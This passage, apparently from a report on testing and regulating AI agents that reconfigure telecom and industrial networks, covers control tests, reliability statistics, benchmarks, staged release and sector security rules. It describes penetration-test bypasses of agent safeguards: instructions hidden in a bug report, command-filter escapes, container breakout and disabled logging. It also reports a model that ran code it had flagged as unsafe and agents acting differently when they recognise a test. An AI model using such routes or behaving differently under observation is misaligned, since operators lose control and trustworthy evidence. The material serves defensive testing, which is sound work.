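| Human approval | Leave one request unanswered; alter another after approval | The first expires after 15 minutes; the second needs new approval |
| Logging | Cut the connection to the log collector during a repair | The gateway refuses new changes, and no entry is missing afterwards |
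| Monitoring | Disconnect five cells just after a change | An alarm sounds within 15 minutes, and engineers identify the right change |
| Means of stopping | Press stop halfway through a two-command route change | No new change gets through, and the hundred cells keep a route |
| Rollback | Make a route change that also locks engineers out | The old route returns within ten minutes without a login |

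The logging test is easy to overlook. If the gateway keeps accepting changes while the collector is down, an attacker can disable the collector and then make changes without leaving a record. Engineers should also combine tests, for example by pressing stop while the collector is down, because a storm can cause several failures at once.

Passing a test once is good evidence that a fixed rule works, because the gateway treats the same request the same way each time. It is much weaker evidence for a control that depends on a person or a second AI model, so the operator has to measure how often such a control catches bad requests, as with the planted requests used to test approvers.

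### What clean runs prove

The agent itself can act differently on identical inputs, so its tests can only give a rate. If it fails at a rate *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For large *n*:

*upper limit = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n*

After 3,000 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. The hypothetical agent makes 73,000 changes a year, so it could still make up to about 73 bad ones. The true number may be zero, but 3,000 runs aren't enough to show that.

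A single failure in the 3,000 runs raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, or 115 bad changes a year. If the developers fix the fault, the repaired agent is a different agent and its count of runs starts again at zero, so they can't rerun only the failed case and report a clean record.

Bracciale and colleagues base their target for agents on the "five nines" (99.999%) reliability of telecom networks. An agent would meet it by damaging another service in no more than about 1 run in 100,000, and they say no current system is near that. An operator relying on test runs alone would need 300,000 without such damage to show that an agent meets the target, which would take more than four years at 200 runs a day. With a hundred copies of a test network and five minutes per run, the testing would take about ten days, but the operator would struggle to find 300,000 cases that really differ.

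### Similar cases and deliberate attackers

Similar test cases add little evidence. In *NetConfArena*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 480 network configuration tasks from 96 templates by varying details such as addresses and router names, which they acknowledge does not create fundamentally different situations. If an agent passed all 480, the upper limit on its failure rate would appear to be 0.6%. But if an agent that passes one version of a template always passes the other four, there are only 96 independent tests, and the limit is 3.1%.

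The limit also applies only to the mix of cases in the test. If 2,990 of the 3,000 runs simulate quiet days, they provide almost no evidence of how the agent would perform in a storm. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) also warns that faults from public sources may be in a model's training data, which could bias its measured performance. The operator's own unpublished faults make a better test.

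The calculation doesn't hold against an attacker, because it assumes failures are accidental. If one ticket wording in 3,000 makes the agent misbehave, ordinary technicians will rarely write it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every day. Even guessing works if the attacker can try many times. An attack that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. In one of the penetration tests by Eykholt and colleagues, the agent's detailed replies to failed attacks also helped attackers improve their next attempt, and they could practise on their own projects first.

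### How agents score on benchmarks

Published benchmarks can help an operator decide which agents to test. *ITBench* (Jha, 2025) reported how well agents handled IT incidents and security compliance. *ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026) tests how well newer models find the cause of failures in Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many servers. No leading model had reached 50% when the benchmark launched in May 2026. The individual scores below come from a secondary summary, tokenfeed's *AI can't fix your Kubernetes cluster yet*.

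*CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) turns real telecom maintenance cases into 234 tasks for agents. The tasks include finding the cause of a fault and working out the path that traffic takes through the network.

| Benchmark | Task | Agent or model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha (2025) | Resolve IT incidents | Leading models of the time | 11.4% |
| Jha (2025) | Handle compliance and security cases | Leading models of the time | 25.2% |
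| Artificial Analysis and IBM (May 2026) | Find the cause of a Kubernetes incident | Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% |
| | | GPT-5.5 | 46% |
| Yan and colleagues (August 2026) | Find the cause of a telecom fault | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 47.6% |
| | | Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 34.9% |
| Yan and colleagues (August 2026) | Work out a traffic path | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 88.0% |
| | | Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 32.4% |
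| Liu and colleagues (August 2026) | Configure an emulated network | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.2% |
| Bracciale and colleagues (September 2026) | Change a customer's service in an emulated network | One model, typing raw commands | 0 of 6 |
| | | The same model, sending structured requests | 6 of 6 |

In the two IT incident tests, the earlier agents had to resolve the incident while the later ones only had to find its cause, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure a year's progress. Suppliers keep releasing new models, so future agents may score higher.

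On the telecom tasks, human experts found 81% of the causes and 96% of the paths. The best agent came close on paths but was far behind on causes. On 19 tasks, it found the cause 14 times when it could inspect the fault directly and 7 times when it couldn't, which matters in a storm, when some equipment can't be reached. In 47 of the 60 cases where it named the right cause, it had skipped at least one check the experts considered necessary. That count is based only on the experts' own route to the answer, but an engineer asked to approve the repair would still want to see those checks.

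High scores on configuration tasks also call for caution. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed about one task in seven, and even a configuration that passes could cut off an unrelated customer, because the tests by Liu and colleagues check for an unwanted effect only if the task explicitly forbids it.

Bracciale and colleagues' result suggests that an agent's tools can matter as much as its model. Using raw commands, the agent completed about 85% of the job before reaching its 40-step limit. When it instead used a structured request, which software checked and applied as a unit, it finished in three steps. None of the study's 88 runs damaged another customer's service. Even if all 88 count as independent, the upper limit on the rate of such damage is 3.4%, and much of the protection came from the network, which kept customers separate.

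An operator should score whole repairs, not single answers, because small errors add up. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 20 incidents in running software, on which agents take 68 steps on average. If each step has an independent 1% chance of an uncorrected error, only about half of 68-step runs will be free of such errors.

### What the penetration tests found

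In a penetration test, security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. The two products that Eykholt and colleagues attacked were a coding assistant and a platform for building agents. Several safeguards failed:

- **Approval.** The coding assistant's developers treated a user's request for help with a bug report as consent to everything the agent did next. But an attacker could hide instructions in the report so that the user saw blank space while the agent read the full text.
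- **Command filter.** The assistant could run only commands on an approved list. Some of these had little-known options for starting other programs, which let the testers run any code they liked.
- **The model's judgement.** On the platform, the model recognised a piece of code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging function also let users run code without involving the model.
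- **Isolation.** From inside the assistant's container, the testers connected to an outside server and reached storage that held copies of other users' code.
- **Monitoring.** Existing systems did not flag the attack, because the commands came from a trusted internal service and not from an outside address.

A reviewer using a checklist could have marked approval, filtering and monitoring as present in the coding assistant. Access to its source code sped up the testers' work, but they say a determined attacker could have done the same without it.

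The invented operator's engineers can turn these findings into tests. They can compare the raw text of a ticket with what the approver sees on screen, and try every option of every permitted command. They should also attack from inside the agent's environment to see whether that triggers an alarm.

The same researchers reviewed OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, in February 2026. Its permission rules had become so complicated that users could easily write a policy that didn't do what they meant, and an audit of the settings could miss the difference. Acceptance tests should therefore start from what must never happen to the network. Tests based on the policy file will only confirm that the gateway follows the policy, including any mistakes in it.

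### Agents that recognise a test

ASD's ACSC warns that an agent may be able to recognise a test. This can distort the results in either direction. A model may act more carefully because it appears to be monitored, or more recklessly because nothing real appears to be at stake, as in Anthropic's simulation. The operator therefore can't correct for the distortion by adding a fixed safety margin.

The agencies consider it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate agents and their architectures because current tests have other weaknesses. Results can change with small differences in wording and vary between scenarios, and the tests only partly reflect real conditions.

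Their view applies mainly to evidence about what the model will do. If it held for every kind of test, no agent could meet a baseline that requires proof. A gateway blocks a six-degree tilt whether or not the model detects a test, so engineers can check that control reliably. The agencies are still right to include the architecture, because control tests show that the attacks someone thought of will fail but can't rule out others, as OpenAI found with its package service.

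Operators can partly compensate for test awareness. The agencies recommend varying the timing of tests, the agent's tools, its autonomy and the presence of other agents. They also suggest drawing several answers to the same prompt, which can reveal behaviour that one answer would miss. The operator can then compare the agent's behaviour in the lab and in live work. If the agent requests a forbidden change on 1 in 1,000 tickets in the lab and on 8 in 1,000 live ones, the lab tests understated the problem. Making that comparison safely requires a period in which the agent sees live data but can't act on it.

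### Four stages of release

The agencies recommend a phased deployment in which failures also reduce the access and autonomy an agent has already gained. The table applies this approach to the hypothetical operator, using invented criteria.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Entry criteria | Exit criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing only | Read live alarms and write diagnoses, with no power to change anything | Passes the isolation, logging and stop tests; diagnoses 500 past faults as well as engineers did | Four weeks of diagnoses at least as accurate as those of the engineers on duty |
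| Proposing changes | Propose up to 50 changes a day, each needing an engineer's approval | Passes every control test | 3,000 proposals, with an upper limit on harmful ones below 1%; an explanation for every forbidden request |
| Acting in one region | Change tilt and power by itself on 200 cells; routes still need approval | Every shift has rehearsed a stop and a rollback | 90 days, including a major outage, real or staged; service no worse than in similar regions |
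| Acting widely | The same, in one more region at a time | Two stable weeks in the last region added | None; a retest trigger sends it back |

Reviewing 50 proposals a day at four minutes each takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, and the operator needs 60 days to collect 3,000. The agent can pass with up to 20 harmful proposals, which puts the upper limit on its rate of harmful proposals at 0.97%. At full volume, a 1% rate would mean two harmful changes a day. The operator was willing to accept that many bad tilt changes, but it would be far too many for route changes, so the agent has to qualify separately for each class of action.

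Letting the agent act in one region adds few changes to the count. The region has 5% of the cells, so the agent makes about ten changes a day there, or 900 in 90 days. Even if none of them goes wrong, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.33%. This stage is meant to test what approval had hidden, such as how the agent responds to the results of its own changes and how quickly staff notice a bad one. The exit criteria include an outage because 90 days without one would not test either very hard.

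The operator should set the criteria for each stage before it begins. Someone outside the team that wants to launch the agent should decide whether the agent has met them. Otherwise, a team that records 25 harmful proposals may find reasons to discount five of them.

### What sends an agent back for retesting

Test results apply only to the version of the agent that was tested. Wu includes changes to an agent's model, tools, prompts and memory in the upgrade phase of its life cycle, and any of these can alter its behaviour. Changing a setting can also alter it. When Liu and colleagues switched on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before acting, its pass rate fell from 85.2% to 73.8%. In 7.9% of runs it submitted its work without trying to configure anything, sometimes after sending several actions at once and receiving an error message.

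| Change | What to repeat | Where the agent resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Model version or setting | Task tests and simulated attacks | Observing only |
| Prompt or memory | Task tests and simulated attacks | Proposing changes |
| New tool | Access, isolation and rollback tests for that tool | Proposing changes, for actions that use it |
| New permission | Access and rollback tests, with a new estimate of exposure | Proposing changes, for the new action |
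| Gateway, policy or router software | All control tests | Its previous stage, once it passes |

These triggers apply no matter who makes the change. Wu notes that the model, the computers it runs on, the agent framework and the tools may all come from different companies, which an operator may find hard to hold to account. The operator's contracts should fix the version of each part and require notice before any change.

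To detect changes a supplier makes without notice, the operator can give the agent the same 50 test cases every night. Suppose the agent normally passes 95% of them, and an alarm sounds if it fails seven or more. If its true pass rate drops to 80%, the alarm will sound on about 90% of nights. If the rate stays at 95%, the alarm will still sound by chance about four times a year. A drop to 93% would probably go unnoticed for some time, so the nightly test can't replace a contract. The test may also catch some of what Wu calls agent drift, a gradual decline that rarely produces an obvious failure.

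The first three stages take about six months. If the supplier retires each model version after six months and each new version must repeat them, the agent will never leave testing. Operators may then be tempted to skip retests or put off security updates. Testing the controls separately reduces the retesting needed, because most of those results remain valid when only the model changes.

The operator can also run the new version in observing mode beside the old one and give both the same alarms. If they propose the same change in 190 of 200 cases a day, engineers need to study only the other ten, which takes 40 minutes at four minutes each. This comparison can't reveal mistakes that both versions make, but the old version was already making those before the upgrade.

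## What sector security rules already require

Before putting an AI agent on a live network, an operator must satisfy regulators' security rules as well as its own release tests. Most of these rules predate AI agents and don't mention them, but they still apply because they make the operator responsible for the network regardless of who or what changes its settings. The difficulty is usually in applying a clause written about people to software that chooses its own actions.

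### The UK's binding duties

The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires every provider of a public telecom network or service in the United Kingdom to identify, reduce and prepare for the risk of a "security compromise", which includes anything that compromises a network's availability or performance. If the invented operator's agent cut off a hundred cells by mistake, that would be a security compromise even though no attacker was involved. Ofcom, the telecom regulator, can fine a provider up to 10% of its relevant turnover.

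The Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022 set specific duties under this general one. They apply to all but the smallest companies and don't mention AI. Any account that can change a security critical function needs multi-factor authentication, meaning at least two different proofs of identity, such as a password and a code from a separate device. An agent has no second device to check, so the operator could let only the gateway hold such accounts and have an engineer unlock them for each approved change.

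The rule on changes is harder to apply to agents. One authorised person has to propose any significant or manual change to a security critical function, and another has to approve it. An agent isn't a person, so an agent's proposal and one engineer's approval may not be enough. In the invented network, changes to a core router's filter already need two engineers, which should satisfy even a strict reading if one of them formally adopts the agent's proposal. Route changes need only one engineer, which may be too few if a change affecting 2.5% of the cells is "significant". The same regulation requires providers to make changes through automated functions where possible, though its drafters were probably thinking of scripts rather than agents.

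Providers also have to control supplier risks through their contracts and keep a written plan for losing a supplier. For an agent, that plan should cover the model's supplier. Providers must keep both online and offline copies of the information needed to run the network normally. They must also inform Ofcom as soon as reasonably practicable when a compromise significantly affects the network.

The government's Telecommunications Security Code of Practice (2022) explains how to comply. It groups providers by annual turnover and gives the two larger groups (£50 million or more) staged deadlines that run to March 2028. A provider may depart from the code, but Ofcom can demand an explanation and a court can take the code into account. The government consulted on revisions in 2025, so an operator should check which edition applies before matching an agent's controls to the code's measures.

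### India's draft for telecom AI

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) has drafted guidelines specifically on responsible AI in telecom, but they are not yet in force. TRAI's *What's New* (2026) lists the draft under 30 October. TelecomTalk's *TRAI Proposes That Telcos Track Customer Reports of AI Harm* (2026) reports that TRAI extended the comment deadline from 27 November to 4 December after some stakeholders asked for more time.

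The draft covers companies with a telecom licence or authorisation that use, or plan to use, AI in their networks or services. As Mint reports, TRAI defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The definition allows for different levels of autonomy, so it covers both agents and older programs that use machine learning to optimise antennas.

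Each company would keep an inventory of its active, inactive and decommissioned AI systems. It would rate every system as high, medium or low risk based on its importance to the network, financial and operational effects, and possible impact on consumers. The board would approve an internal AI policy, file it with TRAI within seven working days after it takes effect, and review it at least once a financial year. A designated officer would have to approve the use of any AI system, whatever its risk rating.

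These ratings apply to whole systems, not single actions. The invented operator would probably have to rate its agent high because of the routes, but it would still need its own list of actions that require approval. The draft calls for human oversight of every AI system through a mechanism the company defines in advance, so the company can choose between approval and supervision.

Change control in the draft concerns the AI system more than the network. Companies would carry out validation, conformity and impact assessments before deploying or modifying a system. Khaitan & Co's *Accountability By Design* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists accuracy, robustness, explainability, fairness and human oversight among the subjects of these assessments. Which changes need assessment depends on what counts as a modification. An operator that edits its agent's prompt every week would need about 52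 rounds of assessment a year if each edit counted, but if only a new model counted, it could give the agent a dangerous new tool without any assessment. Until TRAI defines a modification, operators could reasonably use their own retest triggers.

Under the draft, a company would be accountable for the outcomes of its AI whether it built or bought the system. This includes AI inside purchased equipment, and Hindustan Times' *Telecom regulatory body wants companies to report serious AI failures* notes that companies would have to get details of such AI from their suppliers. Khaitan & Co adds that contracts would need enforceable terms on audits, inspections, incidents and the division of risk. An operator with little bargaining power over a large model supplier may find those terms hard to obtain, but it would still be accountable.

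Companies would sort AI incidents into four severity levels, report the critical and high ones to TRAI, and keep a central record of all incidents, including those during testing. Business Standard reports that TRAI has not defined the levels or set a reporting deadline. Barik (2026), in The Indian Express, lists material malfunctions and recurring failures among the serious incidents. Under that wording, the hypothetical operator can't tell whether to report its agent's bad antenna tilts, because each of the roughly two a day it accepts is trivial, but together they are a recurring failure.

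It is unclear how much force the final text will have. Satya N. Gupta, a former principal adviser at TRAI, described the proposals to Mint as guidance and a code of conduct, "rather than mandates or directives". Khaitan & Co says the draft sets no penalties of its own, although violations of other laws would still have consequences under those laws. Companies would still have to file a policy with TRAI, which could hold them to it after an outage.

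Indian operators already have binding security duties that don't depend on the draft. The Telecommunications (Telecom Cyber Security) Rules 2024 require them to adopt a security policy, carry out audits and appoint a chief security officer. They must report a security incident to the central government within six hours of becoming aware of it, and within 24 hours they must supply details such as the number of users affected.

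TRAI has also issued binding rules on AI that talks to customers. TelecomTalk reports that an amendment of 2 November 2026 requires complaint centres to tell customers when they are dealing with an AI agent and to offer human help for at least 16 hours a day. The AI disclosure rule takes effect 90 days after official publication. The invented operator's complaints agent works for staff and never speaks to customers, so this rule would not apply to it.

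### NIS2 in the European Union

NIS2 is the EU's 2022 directive on cyber security in important sectors. It covers providers of public telecom networks and services whatever their size, and puts medium-sized and larger ones in its stricter class of "essential" entities. It binds companies through national laws, which EU countries had to adopt by 17 October 2024. Several missed that date, so an operator in more than one country may face different rules in each. For essential entities, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

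The directive's required measures include access control, multi-factor authentication where appropriate, supply chain security, backups, crisis management, and security in buying, developing and maintaining systems. A company's management must approve the measures, oversee them and take training. AI is not on the list, and the directive contains no detailed procedure for approving a configuration change.

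Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 requires companies to document changes, test them according to risk and assess their impact before making them. In an emergency, a company may depart from the procedure but has to record why. The regulation covers a fixed list of digital businesses, including cloud services, data centres, domain name services and managed service providers. Running a phone network isn't on the list, though operators can easily assume that the regulation applies to them. An operator that also has a cloud business falls under the regulation for that business, so two copies of the same agent, one on the radio network and one in the cloud, could face different rules. Applying the stricter rule to both would be simpler than maintaining two procedures.

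An operator has to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after the notification. A bad route set by mistake can qualify, since the directive covers accidents as well as attacks. The early warning has to say whether the operator suspects a malicious act. This is hard to judge while a prompt injection still looks like an ordinary error, but rerunning the agent on its saved inputs may reveal the cause in time for the 72-hour notification.

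### The United States after the FCC's reversal

The FCC adopted a general security duty for US carriers in January 2025 and withdrew it that November. It adopted the duty after Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign that broke into several American carriers. The FCC interpreted a 1994 wiretapping law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, as requiring carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. It also proposed requiring carriers to write cybersecurity plans and certify them every year. A new FCC majority concluded that the January ruling had misread the law, rescinded it, and dropped the proposal in favor of voluntary commitments by the carriers.

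This left US carriers without a general federal rule on who may change a router's settings or how to test the change first. Carriers must still protect customer data and report breaches of it, and the FCC bars them from using federal subsidies to buy equipment on its list of security threats.

Carriers also have to report large outages. For phone networks, the usual threshold is an outage of at least 30 minutes that potentially affects 900,000 user-minutes (users multiplied by minutes affected). If each of the invented operator's cells serves 1,000 phones, losing 30 cells for half an hour reaches the threshold. The carrier then has 120 minutes from discovery to notify the FCC. The rule applies whatever the cause, so an outage caused by an agent's mistake counts the same as one caused by a cut cable.

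The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires reports to CISA within 72 hours of a substantial cyber incident, but this duty begins only once CISA's final rule takes effect. An American operator that wants a complete set of controls for its agent therefore has to take most of them from voluntary guidance.

### NERC CIP for electricity

In the United States, the power grid is under much tighter rules than the phone network. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and the federal energy regulator can enforce them with fines of over a million dollars per violation per day. The standards apply to companies that own or operate the bulk electric system, meaning large power plants, the high-voltage grid and their control centres. They don't cover most local distribution networks. Companies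 rate their systems as high, medium or low impact, and far fewer requirements apply to low-impact systems.

The standards don't mention AI, and some of their definitions fit an agent badly. CIP-004 requires background checks and security training for people with access to the more important systems. A company can run background checks on the engineers who operate an agent but not on the agent itself. CIP-005 requires multi-factor authentication for interactive remote access, which NERC defines as access that a person initiates. An agent that logs in from outside without a person arguably counts as system-to-system communication instead, which would exempt it from the requirement. CIP-005 partly closes this gap by also requiring companies to be able to detect and disable a supplier's active remote sessions, including those between systems, so a power company could cut off an agent that its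 supplier runs.

For high- and medium-impact systems, CIP-010 requires companies to authorise changes to a recorded configuration. In version 4 of the standard, that record covers the operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches. For high-impact systems, companies must also test changes in a test environment, or in production in a way that limits harm. CIP-010 therefore applies when an agent installs new firmware on a substation controller, but it may not apply when the agent changes the voltage at which the controller trips a breaker, because operating settings aren't on the list. The voltage change could do more damage. Other reliability standards govern protection settings, but a company that relied on CIP-010 alone could leave its agent's most dangerous actions without change control.

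CIP-013 requires companies to have a plan for supply chain risks, and CIP-009 requires them to have recovery plans and test them. Under CIP-008, a company must report an incident within an hour of determining that it is reportable. CIP-008 covers malicious or suspicious events, so an AI agent's accidental error would normally fall under other reporting rules.

### IEC 62443 for industrial control systems

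IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, with separate parts for their owners, suppliers and service providers. The standards are not binding by themselves, and companies that have to follow them are usually required to by a customer's contract or, in some countries, by a regulator. The main published parts were not written for AI.

The standards divide a plant into zones, groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, the connections between them. For each zone, the owner chooses a security level from 1, which protects against accidental misuse, to 4, which protects against skilled attackers with large resources. An agent that reads sensor data in an office zone and sends commands to pumps in a control zone needs a conduit between the two zones, and the owner has to decide what may pass through it. The gateway in front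 of the invented operator's management network also controls what may pass.

The access rules in IEC 62443 suit agents better than those in the NERC standards, because the system requirements in part 3-3 cover software processes as well as people. At higher security levels, each process must have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. Level 4 also requires two people to approve actions that could seriously affect the plant. Part 2-4 covers companies that install and maintain systems for others. The series also requires backups, tested recovery, an orderly process for changes and an incident response process, but it can't impose a legal deadline for reporting incidents to a government.

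Under Part 3-3, security measures must not disrupt essential functions, such as keeping a process safe. This principle can conflict with the usual advice on agents. A gateway that refuses every request when its policy service fails is sensible for an agent that tunes antennas, but if a plant depended on an agent to open a relief valve, the same refusal could burst a pipe. The better design keeps the relief valve on a separate, conventional safety system, so that the gateway can block the agent without affecting the valve.

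### CERT-In's audit guidelines

Of these documents, CERT-In's *Artificial Intelligence Security Auditing Guidelines*, published on 4 November 2026, come closest to a control baseline. They cover AI that organisations in any sector develop, buy or run in India, and foreign systems that serve Indian users or process Indian data. Legal 500's *CERT-In's AI Security Auditing Guidelines* (2026) notes that they exclude automation that follows fixed rules and uses no statistical learning. The guidelines therefore apply to agents but not to fixed automation scripts.

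The guidelines sort systems into four tiers: low, moderate, high and critical. Organisations give a score from one to four to each of eight factors, including the harm a system could do, its autonomy, the number of people affected and whether anyone could reverse the damage. They score the risk before taking controls into account, so a good gateway doesn't lower an agent's tier. Missing information doesn't justify a low score either.

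Two features can raise a system's tier whatever its total score: privileged access to production, and the lack of a reliable way to stop the system, roll it back or put it into a safe state. The invented agent has the first as soon as it can change routes. Rehearsing a stop and a rollback doesn't alter that, but it does give the operator evidence that the second doesn't apply. While the agent can only observe, it may belong in a lower tier, so the operator should rate it again before it starts to act.

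The audit a system needs depends on its risk tier. Low-risk systems need only a self-assessment or a basic internal review, while moderate-risk ones need an independent audit at least once a year by a firm on CERT-In's approved list. High-risk and critical systems need deeper assessment. According to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework*, critical systems also need continuous monitoring and a simulated attack every year, and two or more critical findings lead to a new audit within three months. Organisations with AI in production should keep an "AI bill of materials", a record of the models, datasets, prompts, tools and software behind each system. This would help the invented operator notice when a supplier replaces the agent's model.

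For agents, auditors look at prompt injection, tool permissions, approval for consequential actions, logs and the ability to intervene. Supplier checks include audit rights, incident notices and arrangements for model changes. The Indian Express' *CERT-In sets six-hour reporting deadline for AI security incidents* adds that prompts and configuration changes must remain traceable throughout a system's life.

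The guidelines use mandatory wording but have weak legal force. They give no legal basis, start date or penalty. Mint's *Centre issues transparency, safety guidelines for AI* reports that they legally bind only the auditors on CERT-In's list, and quotes an official saying they "remain firmly for security audits". They can still matter to an operator, because the auditor who examines its systems has to follow them.

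Separate guidelines from July 2025 make such audits compulsory. Aryan (2025) explains in *Cert-In makes annual cybersecurity audit mandatory for companies* that they require a third-party audit of digital systems at least once a year, least privilege for staff, and multi-factor authentication for remote access. They also call for an audit before any major change, including a configuration adjustment that affects critical infrastructure. Read literally, that might mean an audit before each of the invented agent's ten daily route changes, which no operator could manage. A workable reading is that the major changes are the agent's launch and any later extension of its permissions.

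*CERT-In's AI Audit Rules Need Teeth* (2026), an opinion piece in The Quint, argues that only log retention and six-hour incident reporting have clear force, because both come from CERT-In's 2022 directions. Even these requirements may have had little effect. Less than a year after the six-hour rule began, official replies to information requests showed that only 15 entities had reported an incident in time. The article also identifies a loophole in the tiers, which is that a company that rates its own agent low may never be audited, even though an auditor could overrule that rating.

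The six-hour reporting deadline starts only when an organisation notices an incident. None of the Indian organisations whose systems AI agents entered before October's advisory had noticed the intrusions. That also makes it less reassuring that, as an unnamed official told Rediff, the government had seen no "untoward incident happening at any telco". Not every outage caused by an agent would be reportable either, since The Quint notes that an ordinary AI error isn't automatically a security incident, whereas a compromised model may be.

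### When the EU AI Act treats an agent as high-risk

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly, without the need for national laws. Its high-risk list includes AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Critical digital infrastructure includes public telecom networks, but an agent working in one falls in this category only if it is intended as a safety component.

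The Act defines a safety component as a part that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. For infrastructure, a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act) narrows this to systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. Examples are water pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in data centres. The recital excludes parts that serve only cyber security.

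| Agent | Probable class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Watches battery temperature at cell sites and cuts the power to prevent fires | High-risk | It directly protects people and equipment |
| Blocks intruders on the management network | Outside | It serves only cyber security |
| Tilts antennas to improve coverage | Outside | A bad tilt worsens reception and rarely endangers anyone |
| Changes routes that carry emergency calls | Disputed | It has no safety function, but its failure can endanger lives |
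| Summarises equipment manuals for staff | Outside | It has no safety function |

The route-changing agent is hard to classify. Under the recital it looks like an ordinary part of running the network rather than a protective device, but the definition would require an operator to explain why failed emergency calls don't endanger health. A recital helps to interpret an article but can't override it. An operator in doubt should record its reasoning before launch, and would be wise to build the agent as if the stricter classification applied.

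An agent on the high-risk list can be exempt from high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A diagnosis agent might qualify if its notes go to an engineer, but the case for exemption is much weaker if they go straight to a repair agent. Anyone relying on the exemption has to document the assessment and register the system.

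A high-risk system must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logs, accuracy and cyber security. People must be able to oversee and interrupt it. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it into service under its own name. An operator that builds an agent for its own use is therefore a provider. An operator that buys one has fewer duties, mainly to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs. A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

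These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure category. Systems already in use by then generally come under them only after a significant change in design. An operator that launches early to avoid the duties may not avoid them for long, because agents change so often. The duties don't apply to agents outside the high-risk class, but NIS2 still applies to the networks those agents change.

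### The rules compared

"Binding" in the first table means that an authority can penalise an operator for breaking the rule.

| Rule | Binding? | Whom it covers | Names AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Act and regulations | Yes; the code of practice is guidance | Public telecom providers; the regulations exempt the smallest | No |
| TRAI draft | No, still a draft | Licensed or authorised Indian telecom companies that use or plan to use AI | Yes |
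| India's telecom cyber security rules | Yes | Indian telecom companies | No |
| NIS2 | Yes, through national law | Telecom providers of any size, and other sectors | Not in its required measures |
| Regulation 2024/2690 | Yes | Listed digital businesses, not phone networks as such | No |
| FCC rules | Yes, but no general security duty since November 2025 | US carriers | No |
| NERC CIP | Yes | Owners and operators of the bulk electric system | No |
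| IEC 62443 | Only through a contract or another rule | Owners, suppliers and service providers of industrial systems | No |
| CERT-In's AI audit guidelines | Only on approved auditors | AI systems in India or serving Indian users | Yes, including agents |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Providers and users of AI safety components | Yes |

The second table leaves out rules that say little about these subjects.

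| Rule | Access | Change control | Suppliers | Resilience | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Act and regulations | Multi-factor authentication for critical functions | Two people for significant or manual changes | Contracts and a plan for losing a supplier | Online and offline copies | As soon as reasonably practicable |
| TRAI draft | Officer approves each AI system | Assessment before deployment or modification | Due diligence, disclosure, audit terms | Assessment of robustness | Critical and high severity; no time set |
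| NIS2 | Access control and multi-factor authentication | Secure development and maintenance | Supply chain security | Backups and crisis management | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report |
| FCC rules | Protection of customer data | No general rule | Limits on listed equipment | Some duties for emergency calls | 120 minutes for large phone outages |
| NERC CIP | Vetted staff; control of remote access | Authorised changes to recorded configurations | Supply chain plan | Tested recovery plans | One hour for reportable cyber incidents |
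| IEC 62443 | Identity and limited rights for people and software | Managed changes | Separate parts for suppliers | Backups; essential functions keep running | Internal process only |
| CERT-In's AI audit guidelines | Checks on tool permissions | Traceable prompts and configurations | Audit rights and notice of model changes | Higher tier if nobody can stop or undo it | Six hours, under the 2022 directions |
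| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Human oversight and cyber security | New assessment after a substantial modification | Duties on providers | Robustness and fallback plans | 15 days, or two for serious disruption |

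## How a baseline is justified against sector rules

Most sector rules don't mention AI agents, so an operator has to work out which of an agent's controls satisfy which rule, and may have to defend the answer to a regulator. For each rule, the operator can record what the rule requires, the harm it is meant to prevent, the agent control that helps prevent that harm, the evidence that the control works, and what remains uncovered.

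A control can meet the wording of a sector rule without serving its purpose. For example, the UK regulations require multi-factor authentication for accounts that can change critical functions. An engineer could meet that wording by keeping the agent's password and its one-time code generator on the same server. But anyone who broke into that server would have both, and the rule is meant to prevent a single theft from giving access.

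### Mapping access scoping

The table maps the invented agent's access limits to the UK Government's 2022 telecom security regulations. It also maps the access limits of an agent that sets pump speeds at a hypothetical water company to part 3-3 of the IEC 62443 industrial control standards.

| Step | UK telecom regulations | IEC 62443, part 3-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Limit each person's access to critical functions to what is strictly necessary; give each user or system its own credential | At higher security levels, give each software process its own identity and only the permissions its task needs |
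| Purpose | Prevent unauthorised access and limit what a thief can do with one account | Keep a fault or intruder in one process from controlling the rest of the plant |
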